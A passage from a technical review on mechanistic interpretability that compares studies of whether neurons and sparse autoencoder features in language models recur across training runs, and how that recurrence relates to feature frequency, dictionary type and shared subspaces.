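Dravid and colleagues describe a feature's importance as reflecting its frequency, how much it helps with prediction and how relevant it is to the task, so a rare feature can be more important than a common one. Suppose one feature is present on 1% of tokens and lowers the loss by 0.01 each time, while another is present on 0.01% of tokens and lowers it by 2. The average gain per token is 0.0001 for the common feature and 0.0002 for the rare one. The model therefore predicts that common features recur more than rare ones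 only to the extent that common features are also more important.

Some evidence suggests that matched neurons are more important than others. Gurnee and colleagues note that universal neurons have large weights even though the training method penalises large weights, which suggests that their benefit outweighs the penalty. Nandan and colleagues silenced neurons and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Silencing all the universal neurons had a large effect, especially in the first layer, while silencing all the others reportedly had very little. This is surprising, because the others make up about 94% of the neurons, and the result needs replication.

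Evidence from image networks is less favourable. Mahner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a dimension contributed to a network's representation and how widely other networks shared it. They compared dimensions rather than neurons, and their measure of contribution differs from importance for the task, so their result doesn't directly contradict the model. But it is a reason not to assume that networks always share the features they rely on most.

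### Matched neurons become more selective

The model also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the rest become more mixed. In the example with $\beta = 2$, the average isolation of matched neurons grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons.

Dravid and colleagues tested this in language models by comparing each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. They calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is high when a neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for unmatched neurons. The matching rule doesn't guarantee this result, because the matching used activations and this test used output weights.

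In vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of neurons judged to have a single feature rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among the rest. GPT-5.4's judgements were informative but imperfect. When asked to predict which new images would activate a neuron, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

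One matched neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages. Dravid and colleagues selected the functions that activated the neuron most, taking as many as there were JavaScript functions in the collection. This selection scored 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match with the actual JavaScript functions. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, which also seemed to respond to JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection.

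If larger networks have room to isolate less important features, and these features tend to be rarer, the matched neurons in larger networks should also respond to more specialised content. To test this, Dravid and colleagues found the 20 passages that most strongly activated each matched neuron in Pythia and compared where those passages came from with the mix of sources in the text as a whole. In larger models, more of these passages were code and mathematics, and fewer were general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models learned from the same mixture and amount of text, so the shift wasn't due to larger models seeing more code. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no similar shift.

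Rarity can't fully explain the change. Conversation makes up about 4% of the text, nearly as little as mathematics at 3%, and code makes up 12%. If larger models simply added neurons for rarer kinds of text, conversation should have become more prominent, as mathematics did, but it became less prominent. Code and mathematics may contain more regular patterns that help with prediction, which would make their features more important in the model's sense. The categories are also too broad to measure the frequency of individual features, since a particular programming construct can be common within code and a particular phrase rare within prose.

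## Two dictionary studies of Pythia-160M: does similarity rise with frequency?

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the features that neurons mix, so a dictionary feature's firing rate should indicate how common a feature is better than a neuron's does. Two studies of the language model Pythia-160M used dictionaries to test whether frequent features recur more than rare ones, and their results seem to conflict. Song and colleagues found that similarity between runs rises steadily with frequency. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features recur in every run and the rarest in none, but also that many features with no counterpart fire more often than features found in every run.

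Both studies retrained the dictionary but not the language model. They can therefore show whether the dictionary method finds common features more reliably than rare ones, but not whether separately trained models share common features more often than rare ones. The method's reliability affects the noise ceiling for comparing two models.

### Nine dictionaries for one feed-forward layer

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features on the output of Pythia's sixth feed-forward layer, or MLP. They used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile. Every run used the same data in the same order, and only the starting weights differed.

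Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same feature in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Under this strict rule, two runs shared 42% of their features.

The matches fall into two fairly distinct groups, one with high similarity and one with low. The average similarity was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 when they disagreed. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, gave the shared portion as 53% for dictionaries of the same size on the same layer. The paper doesn't explain why its figure differs, so a difference of ten percentage points between two studies of this kind may not mean much.

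Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would have no counterpart in eight runs. Some features must therefore be more likely to recur than others. If 35% never recur and the overall rate is 42%, the rest recur in about 65% of the other runs on average.

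The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would remain unique to one run no matter how many more they trained. But this extrapolates from only nine runs.

The lowest overlap came from Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested. Two dictionaries with about 131,000 features each, trained on one of its feed-forward layers, shared only 30% of their features. The language model, the dictionary size and the training text all differ from the Pythia experiment, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of model size.

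### Frequent features without counterparts

Paulo and Belrose counted how often each feature in one of the nine dictionaries fired on 10 million tokens of the Pile. They then plotted each feature's count against its average similarity to its matches in the other eight.

The features that fired most often had counterparts in all eight, and those that fired least often had none. This apparent positive gradient describes only the few features at either extreme, and Paulo and Belrose had to magnify the small counts in their histogram to make them visible.

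Across the rest of the dictionary, however, many features with no counterpart fired more often than features found in all nine runs, and frequency seemed to fall as average similarity rose. Paulo and Belrose call the overall relationship non-monotonic, meaning it changes direction. They show this only in plots, without a correlation or a table, so it is hard to judge how strong the reversal is.

EleutherAI's post suggests that the frequent unshared features arise from feature splitting, in which several features divide one concept, and from absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with L may not fire on "lion" if the dictionary has another feature for "lion". If specific features take over different words in another run, the two runs' general features will differ even though both are common.

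In the later paper, Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause. Absorption increases with longer training, but so does agreement between their runs. They also tested these dictionaries for absorption and found none, although researchers have mostly used that test on the residual stream, and it may not work well on feed-forward layers.

Splitting could still plausibly explain some of the frequent unshared features. One run had a feature for "the" and other words typical of legal and formal text such as disclaimers and court documents. Its closest available partner in another run responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.27. Since a single dictionary can split "the" among more than a hundred features, two runs could easily divide it differently.

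Some frequent unshared features may also lack a clear meaning. EleutherAI had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then tested how well the explanation predicted which passages activate it. The features with the worst scores fired most often and tended to have low similarity between runs. These features may resemble the neurons that fire often because they mix many features. EleutherAI notes, however, that the scores could also reflect weaknesses in how it generated the explanations.

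Other unshared features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation correctly predicted whether a passage would activate it 86.5% of the time. The matched feature in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features.

### Similarity in five frequency bands

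Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 features on the residual stream after layer 8, using 500 million tokens from a version of the Pile. They matched the decoder vectors one-to-one and recorded the cosine similarity of every pair, without a threshold. For TopK dictionaries, they grouped the pairs by activation frequency:

| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Share of pairs | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
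|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.8% | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 15.6% | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 61.6% | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 21.8% | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.2% | 0.964 | 0.087 |

Mean similarity rises with each frequency band, from 0.514 for the rarest features to 0.964 for the most frequent. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since even the smallest band's mean has a standard error of about 0.02. But the two extreme bands together contain only 160 pairs, or about 1% of the total, so we can infer little about typical features from them. For the other 99% of pairs, the mean rises only from 0.742 to 0.888.

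Similarity also varies widely within each band. In the band from 2.4 to 54.1 activations per million tokens, the standard deviation is 0.295, twice the rise in the mean across the three middle bands. The figures in the table imply that the frequency bands account for only about 6% of the variance in similarity. Many rare features must therefore recur almost exactly, and some common ones hardly at all. This is consistent with Lim and colleagues' finding that activation frequency only weakly predicts which features are stable.

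Song and colleagues found the same upward trend in three other types of dictionary trained on the same layer, so the trend isn't specific to TopK dictionaries.

They also checked whether features with similar directions have similar meanings. They had GPT-4.1 write an explanation of each feature in a pair and rate how alike the two explanations were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for 20 pairs with a cosine below about 0.11 and 8.3 for 20 pairs with a cosine above 0.58.

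In one of the exceptions, both features responded to the word "yellow" and the explanations scored 9 out of 10, but the cosine similarity was below 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, this feature would count as missing from the other run, even though both runs represent the concept. Features that don't recur individually can also lie in a subspace that does recur, and neither study's matching method would detect this.

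### A synthetic model of common and rare features

To explain the gradient, Song and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial data, for which they knew the true features. They based the feature frequencies on Zipf's law, which describes how a few words in natural language are very common while most are rare. In their simplest version, the data has 10 groups of 80 features each. Group $i$ occurs with probability

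$$p_i = \frac{i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} j^{-\alpha}}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes the common groups more dominant. Each example activates eight features from a single group. The dictionary has only 80 entries for the 800 true features, so it can't represent them all.

After training, Song and colleagues matched each dictionary feature to a true feature and counted how many belonged to each group. The number for group $i$ was roughly

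$$D_i = d_{sae}\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

where $d_{sae}$ is the size of the dictionary. The original version of the paper gives $\beta$ as about 1.4. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version, put it at about 1.34 for $\alpha = 1$ and between roughly 1.26 and 1.46 across the values of $\alpha$ they tried. Because $\beta$ is greater than 1, common groups receive more than their proportional share of the dictionary.

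With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1.4$, the formula gives the following allocation. The last column shows the number of dictionary features in each group divided by the group's 80 true features.

| Group | Probability | Proportional share | Dictionary features with $\beta = 1.4$ | Dictionary features per true feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1% | 27.3 | 37.6 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 17.1% | 13.7 | 14.2 | 0.18 |
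| 5 | 6.8% | 5.5 | 3.9 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 3.4% | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.02 |

The most common group occurs 10 times as often as the least common but receives 25 times as many dictionary features. The dictionary should therefore recover common features better, as Song and colleagues found.

They call the ratio in the last column the local redundancy factor, $R_i = D_i/d$, where $d$ is the number of true features in the group. A group is compressive if $R_i$ is below 1, matched if it is about 1, and redundant if it is above 1. To see how these regimes affect a whole dictionary, they ran separate tests in which all the features were equally common:

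| Regime | True features | Dictionary size | Similarity to true features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressive | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About 0.97 |
| Redundant | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

In the compressive regime, a dictionary has too few entries to represent every feature, and different runs approximate the features differently. In the redundant regime, a dictionary recovers the true features well, but several entries can closely match the same feature. Runs then differ in which of these near-duplicates they learn, so their dictionaries match each other less closely than they match the true features.

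No group in the ten-group model can be redundant, because the whole dictionary has only as many entries as one group has features. Song and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with 50,000 groups of eight features and a dictionary of 1,000 entries. If the exponent of 1.4 also applies there, the most common group would receive about 76 entries, and only about the 23 most common groups would receive at least eight. Similarity between runs rose with frequency in this simulation. The relationship was weak in dictionaries of 80 or 160 entries and strong in one of 10,000.

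Agreement may not rise steadily with frequency, though, because it was highest in the matched regime and lower in the other two. It could rise as features become more common, then fall once the dictionary has more entries than it needs for them. That would help explain why Paulo and Belrose found frequent features that weren't shared. Song and colleagues don't report such a fall in their larger simulation, perhaps because redundancy there wasn't strong enough to reverse the overall trend.

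The simulation also gives the rarest groups very little data. With 100,000 training examples, we expect any group beyond about the 9,600th to appear less than once. For these groups, the simulation can't separate the effect of too few dictionary entries from the effect of too few examples.

### Why the slopes might differ

The studies differ in several ways that could affect the relationship between frequency and recurrence:

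| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of the sixth feed-forward layer | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| Dictionary size | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training text | 8 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Runs | 9 | 3 |
| Matching | One-to-one, on both encoder and decoder | One-to-one, on decoder only |
| Threshold | 0.7 for both vectors | None |
| Frequency of a pair | Frequency in one chosen run | Lower of the two runs' frequencies |
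| Summary | Each feature's average similarity and number of counterparts | Mean similarity in five frequency bands |
| Overall agreement | 42% of features shared | Mean similarity of 0.82 |

The definition of frequency may be the most important difference. Song and colleagues use the lower of a pair's two frequencies as a conservative estimate of how active both features are. This choice has little effect on a good match, because the two features fire about equally often. A poor match may pair a common feature with a rare one, and the pair then counts as rare. Poor matches therefore tend to fall in the rarer bands, which can make similarity rise with frequency even if recurrence doesn't depend on frequency.

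Suppose each of two runs has 500 common features and 500 rare ones, and 400 of each kind recur. One-to-one matching still pairs the remaining 200 features in one run with the remaining 200 in the other. If it pairs them at random, then on average 50 pairs contain two common features, 50 contain two rare ones and 100 contain one of each.

| Frequency of the pair | True matches | Random pairs | Share that are true matches |
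|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| Rare | 400 | 150 | 73% |

Common and rare features are equally likely to recur in this example, but the method produces a 16-point difference. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, about 17% of pairs have a cosine below 0.58, similar to the 20% of pairs that are random in the example. The bias could therefore explain a noticeable part of the gradient in their table. The bias would be smaller if poorly matched features still tend to have similar frequencies. Paulo and Belrose avoid the problem by measuring frequency in only one of the dictionaries.

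Song and colleagues' table also can't show whether similarity falls as frequency rises within a single frequency band. Each band covers a range of more than 20-fold, and one contains 62% of the pairs.

The matching rule probably matters less. If two runs split a common concept slightly differently, the resulting features might have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Song and colleagues would include that 0.6 in their average, while Paulo and Belrose would count the feature as unshared. A threshold can therefore make common concepts seem to recur less. But Paulo and Belrose also found the reversal in average similarity, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

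The effect of layer choice is harder to assess. Features in a feed-forward layer's output may differ in frequency from those in the residual stream, and may be easier or harder to recover. Paulo and Belrose found higher overall overlap for feed-forward layers than for the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia. They don't report whether the way overlap varies with frequency also differs between the two.

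A larger dictionary could raise or lower the slope of similarity against frequency. In Song and colleagues' simulation, larger dictionaries had a steeper positive slope, so we might expect a steeper slope in Paulo and Belrose's larger dictionary. But a larger dictionary also has more room for near-duplicate features of common concepts, which could produce the frequent unshared features that Paulo and Belrose found.

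Both studies found that the rarest features are the least likely to recur, so this finding seems fairly reliable for dictionary reruns. They disagree about the features between the extremes, which are much more numerous. Repeating Song and colleagues' analysis with narrower frequency bands, and with frequencies from only one run, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the statistical methods.

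### Larger dictionaries and longer training

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features. Their strict definition of a match doesn't fully explain this. They also tried a looser rule that ignores cosine similarity and requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings pair a feature with the same partner. More than 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 entries still failed to match.

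Song and colleagues' results on language models are compatible with this, but they suggest that large dictionaries can still be fairly consistent. Their TopK dictionaries had a mean similarity of 0.82 with 16,384 entries on Pythia-160M and 0.79 with 65,536 entries on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. These dictionaries also differ in layer and number of active features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size.

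In Song and colleagues' synthetic model, the simplest explanation for why agreement falls as dictionaries grow is that they already have more entries than there are true features, so the extra entries become near-duplicates. But Song and colleagues assume the opposite for language models, which probably represent far more concepts than a dictionary has entries. Agreement could still fall under that assumption if the extra entries in a larger dictionary mostly represent rarer concepts, and rarer concepts are harder to recover. The average would then drop even though the features in the smaller dictionary recur as well as before.

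In both studies, runs became more similar with longer training, and some types of dictionary in Song and colleagues' experiments were still improving when training ended. Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as much text as Song and colleagues but found less agreement, possibly in part because they updated the weights half as many times. They made about 122,000 updates, one every 65,000 or so tokens, while Song and colleagues made about 244,000, one every 2,048 tokens.

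The number of active features, $k$, may have contributed too. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as $k$ increases. Song and colleagues tried six values of $k$ from 20 to 640 on Pythia and reported the result for 20, which gave the highest agreement. Their score of 0.82 is therefore close to the best they could achieve with TopK, rather than the result of an arbitrary choice of settings.

### Whether L1 or TopK dictionaries are more consistent

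The papers disagree most directly about the type of dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found more recurrence with L1 on GPT-2. Song and colleagues found the reverse on both of their models:

| Dictionary type | Mean similarity, Pythia-160M | Mean similarity, Gemma-2-2B |
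|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Gated dictionaries use one calculation to determine whether a feature fires and another to determine how strongly, and they apply the sparsity penalty only to the first. JumpReLU dictionaries learn a separate firing threshold for each feature.

Dead features may explain some of the disagreement. Song and colleagues average over every feature in the dictionary, and their L1 dictionaries on Pythia had many pairs with a similarity near zero, which they attribute to dead features. If dead features have a similarity of about zero and live ones recur as well as those in the TopK dictionary, about 42% of the L1 dictionary would have to be dead to lower the average from 0.82 to 0.47. They don't report the actual share, so we can't tell whether the live features also recur less.

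The L1 dictionaries might also have done better with other settings. On Pythia, the best penalty was the strongest of the six that Song and colleagues tried, so a stronger one could have raised the score. This explanation is less likely on Gemma, where the best penalty was in the middle of the range and TopK still scored 0.22 higher.

Song and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect TopK dictionaries to be consistent. Let $A$ be the decoder matrix and let $f$ and $f'$ be two lists of feature strengths, each with at most $k$ active features. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if

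$$Af = Af' \ \Rightarrow\ f = f'$$

so that no two sparse combinations of features produce the same activation. Song and colleagues build on an earlier theorem showing that if two dictionaries satisfy this condition and perfectly reconstruct the same, sufficiently varied data with $k$ active features, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. They then prove that a TopK dictionary satisfies the condition if it reconstructs its training data perfectly and the data includes every possible sparse combination.

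Real dictionaries fall far short of these requirements. There are roughly $10^{66}$ ways to choose 20 active features from 16,384, but Song and colleagues trained on only $5 \times 10^8$ tokens. Reconstruction is also imperfect. The conference version therefore describes the theory as one for an idealised setting.

Paulo and Belrose instead emphasise that training can settle on many different solutions, each better than any nearby one. They suspect that TopK makes this worse because a feature switches abruptly between active and inactive as it enters or leaves the top $k$. They conclude that dictionary features are a useful way to divide up a network's activations rather than a complete list of the features it uses. Song and colleagues' synthetic tests suggest that TopK can find the right solution in an easy case. With 16 true features and a dictionary of the same size, the average similarity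 to the true features was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for L1. However, they set $k$ to the true number of active features, which researchers don't know for a real language model.

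## Ninety-six dictionaries trained on one GPT-2 layer

The two Pythia-160M studies used only three or nine dictionaries, which makes it hard to tell how reliably any single feature recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate for each feature the probability that another run will find it. Features that almost never recur fire less than half as often as those that almost always recur. They also contribute less each time they fire, and together they occupy a similar part of the activation space in every run, so rarity alone probably doesn't explain why they fail to recur.

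### Estimating the chance that a feature reappears

Each TopK dictionary had 16,384 features, 64 of them active on each token. It was trained on activations from the residual stream after layer 7, taken over 1 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Every run used the same activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

A feature's reappearance probability, $\hat{p}_i$, is the share of the other 95 runs in which its nearest neighbour has a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

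A feature is stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs) and unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05 (no more than four matches). 52.2% of the features were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and the other 38% fell in between.

The large number of runs makes these labels much more reliable. If a feature has a 50% chance of appearing in each run, and there are only two other runs, it would match in both 25% of the time and in neither 25% of the time, so half the time it would look perfectly stable or perfectly unstable. With 95 other runs, it would almost never receive either label. Even a feature with a 10% chance of appearing in each run would count as unstable only about 3% of the time.

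The unstable share varied widely when Gerasimov and colleagues changed the model, layer and dictionary size:

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
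| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Larger dictionaries had fewer unstable features in some layers and more in others, so Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features may not hold everywhere. The table gives 8.0% for GPT-2's layer 7 with 16,384 features, while the main results give 9.8%, so a difference of a couple of percentage points probably means little.

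### Stable features fire more often

On average, stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens and unstable features on 0.18%. Each token activates 64 of the 16,384 features, so the average frequency across the whole dictionary is about 0.39%. This implies that the features that recur in only some runs average about 0.38%, nearly as much as the stable ones. Unstable features therefore seem to fire less often than the other two groups, but frequency doesn't seem to rise steadily with the probability of reappearing. This fits the one point on which the Pythia-160M studies agree, that the rarest features are the least likely to recur.

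Even this difference may not be robust. Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries one layer earlier in GPT-2 small and found that activation frequency alone predicted stability no better than guessing (0.49, compared with 0.61 on Pythia-70m), although their test left out the rarest features. A few very common features could also raise the average frequency of stable features, even if the typical stable feature is no more frequent than the typical unstable one.

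Stable and unstable features also differ in what they respond to. Gerasimov and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied each feature's tokens are, as Lee and Sun did for a word's contexts, but didn't normalise it. A feature that fires on only one token scores 0, and one that fires equally often on 100 different tokens scores about 4.6. Unstable features tended to have low entropy, and many responded to punctuation or word fragments. More of the stable features responded to a range of words with a related meaning or function. Rarity may explain a little of this, because a feature that fires only a few times in the test text can't fire on many different tokens.

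A language model's explanations of the features showed a similar contrast. Typical unstable features responded to words beginning with "Tor" or "wr", while typical stable ones responded to "no longer", or to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features whose explanations predicted their activity well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Given only the explanations for 100 features, half from each group, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 into stable and unstable.

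This makes the effect of frequency harder to isolate. Words beginning with "Tor" are rare, but a feature for them also responds to spelling rather than meaning, unlike a feature for expressions of purpose. If spelling features recur less often for some other reason, rare features would appear to recur less than common ones even if frequency had no effect.

### Removing four unstable features for each stable one

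To find out how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set the strengths of $N$ randomly chosen stable features in the dictionary to zero, and in a separate test did the same to $4N$ unstable features. They did this after the encoder had run, so no other feature could replace the ones removed. They measured how much of the variance in GPT-2's activations the dictionary still explained. They also put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. For each $N$, they averaged over ten random selections.

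Removing stable features did more damage on both measures. Because deleting features also shortens the reconstructed vector, the researchers repeated the test after rescaling each vector to its original length.

An unstable feature fires on 0.18% of tokens on average and a stable one on 0.44%, but there are four times as many unstable features, so as a group they fire about $4 \times 0.18 / 0.44 \approx 1.6$ times as often. The stable features' greater effect therefore can't be due to more firings, so they must have a larger effect, on average, each time they fire.

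The difference per firing need not be large. If feature directions are roughly perpendicular, the squared error from removing a feature is its frequency times the average square of its strength. For removing $N$ stable features to add more error than removing $4N$ unstable ones, this average square must be more than 1.6 times as large for stable features, so they would need to fire only about 28% more strongly. This is plausible, since more of the stable features had very high average strengths.

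The experiment controls for frequency only on average, because it doesn't match individual features. A stricter test would compare each unstable feature with a stable one that fires equally often. The experiment also measures how features affect reconstruction and prediction, not why they recur, so it can't rule out frequency as a cause of recurrence.

Lim and colleagues come closer to testing that by predicting stability from six statistics, including activation frequency, average strength and contribution to reconstruction. The predictor scored 0.869 with or without frequency, so in their data frequency added no information about stability beyond the other statistics. Frequency could still affect stability indirectly, because a dictionary's training loss depends on how often a feature fires as well as how strongly. A rare, weak feature has little influence on the loss, so training does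 little to fix its direction.

Unstable features can still be useful. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, but some of its features shifted toward less reproducible directions during this training, evidently because those directions helped with reconstruction.

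### A shared space with different directions

Unstable features may fail to recur individually because each run describes the same part of the activation space with different directions. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues put the decoder vectors of the unstable features in one run, $a$, into a matrix $X_a$ and found the $r$ perpendicular directions that account for most of their squared length. They then measured how much of the squared length of the unstable features in another run, $s$, lies along those same directions:

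$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_a(r)\,X_s \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $P_a(r)$ projects a vector onto the $r$ directions from run $a$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ sums the squares of all the entries. A score of 1 means run $a$'s directions contain all of run $s$'s unstable features. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so $r$ random directions would score about $r/768$.

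The directions from one run accurately described the unstable features of other runs. A simple classifier trained to recognise the directions of unstable features in one run could also identify unstable features in another. These features therefore tend to lie in a recognisable part of the activation space, even though their individual directions don't recur.

Unstable features are more concentrated than stable ones, but they still occupy a large part of the space. The researchers estimated its size by the effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set of vectors occupies if it spreads over them evenly. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was 65% of the full 768 dimensions (about 500) for unstable features and 81% (about 620) for stable ones. For features that reappeared in at most 1% of runs, it was 59% (about 450).

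### Why two runs can choose different axes in one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to test whether a shared subspace is enough to make features unstable. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each example was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK dictionaries on these examples with several different seeds.

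The 80 ordinary features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true directions. The 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, but the dictionary features that represented them still spanned subspaces that were much more similar from run to run than expected by chance.

A small example shows how this can happen. A dictionary can use only positive strengths, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point in a plane. Suppose run A learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, while run B learns directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Now take the point $x = (1.5,\ 0.866)$, which lies at 30°:

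$$x = 2\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.866\end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.866\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-0.866\end{pmatrix}$$

The first sum uses run A's directions at 0° and 120°, and the second uses run B's at 60° and 300°. Both reconstruct the point exactly, with two active features and the same total strength, so reconstruction error and sparsity give no reason to prefer either run. But every direction in A is 60° from its nearest neighbour in B, a cosine of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, none of the features recur, even though both runs' directions span the same plane.

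The ordinary features don't allow this freedom. If two of them usually occur separately, a dictionary with both true directions needs only one entry when either occurs. A dictionary that rotated both directions would need two, which uses more of its limit of eight active features. Features in the plane often occur together. If every combination of eight features is equally likely, about half of the examples contain at least two of the 20 in the plane, and two well-placed entries can then replace them all.

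*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) also bases its uniqueness proof on the spark condition that Song and colleagues use. The condition requires every set of $2k$ features to be linearly independent, so no feature can be a weighted sum of the others. With $k = 8$, any 16 of the ordinary features in a 32-dimensional space would normally meet this condition, but the features in the plane do not, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

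But rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low reappearance rate. A cosine cutoff of 0.7 allows angles up to about 45.6°. If a run had four evenly spaced directions in the plane, every direction in the plane would be within 45° of one of them, so every feature there would have a match. The dictionaries must therefore have covered the plane unevenly or mixed its directions with others outside it.

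Rotating features within a subspace prevents more matches when the subspace is larger. The chance that two random directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 is 25% in two dimensions, 15% in three and about 0.8% in ten. Even with 100 random directions in a ten-dimensional subspace, about 44% of features would have no match. Since unstable features in GPT-2 occupy hundreds of dimensions, different runs can easily learn different directions.

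Lim and colleagues found that crowded features recurred more, which seems at odds with this account. They measured how crowded each feature is by its average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected crowded features to be less stable, because different runs could learn different directions from among many similar ones. Crowding was also the best single predictor of stability, with a score of 0.816.

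The matches of stable features seem to be real, even in dense regions, where many directions may be close enough to count as a match by accident. In the most crowded tenth of stable features, the median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its match was 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the least crowded tenth. This test didn't include unstable features, so it doesn't show whether they result from different choices within a shared subspace.

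### Concepts that occupy several dimensions

Some concepts may naturally take up more than one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied concepts whose values form a curve or surface in a network's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a circle, years form a helix, and colours form a curved surface. When the researchers moved the activations along such a shape, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

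A dictionary could represent a circle with a small group of features that are all active at every point, or with features that each cover only part of the circle. Dictionaries trained on Llama mostly did something in between, spreading each concept over many overlapping features. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and fired once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that training runs may divide the same shape in different but equally valid ways, which would make individual features look unstable.

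Their evidence for this comes from different types of dictionary rather than different seeds. The dictionaries' decoder directions aligned only weakly, but their activations aligned strongly on inputs from a single shape, such as the days of the week.

If this also happens between seeds, rarer features could recur less often even when they represent common concepts, because splitting the days of the week among several features would make each one rarer and harder to reproduce. However, the unstable features in GPT-2 tended to respond to fragments of words, which are quite different from days or years. It is unclear whether spelling features also belong to shapes with several dimensions.

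### Longer training and an untrained network

Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries in their main setting on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. With more data, the unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%, which suggests that instability is not only a sign of unfinished training. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

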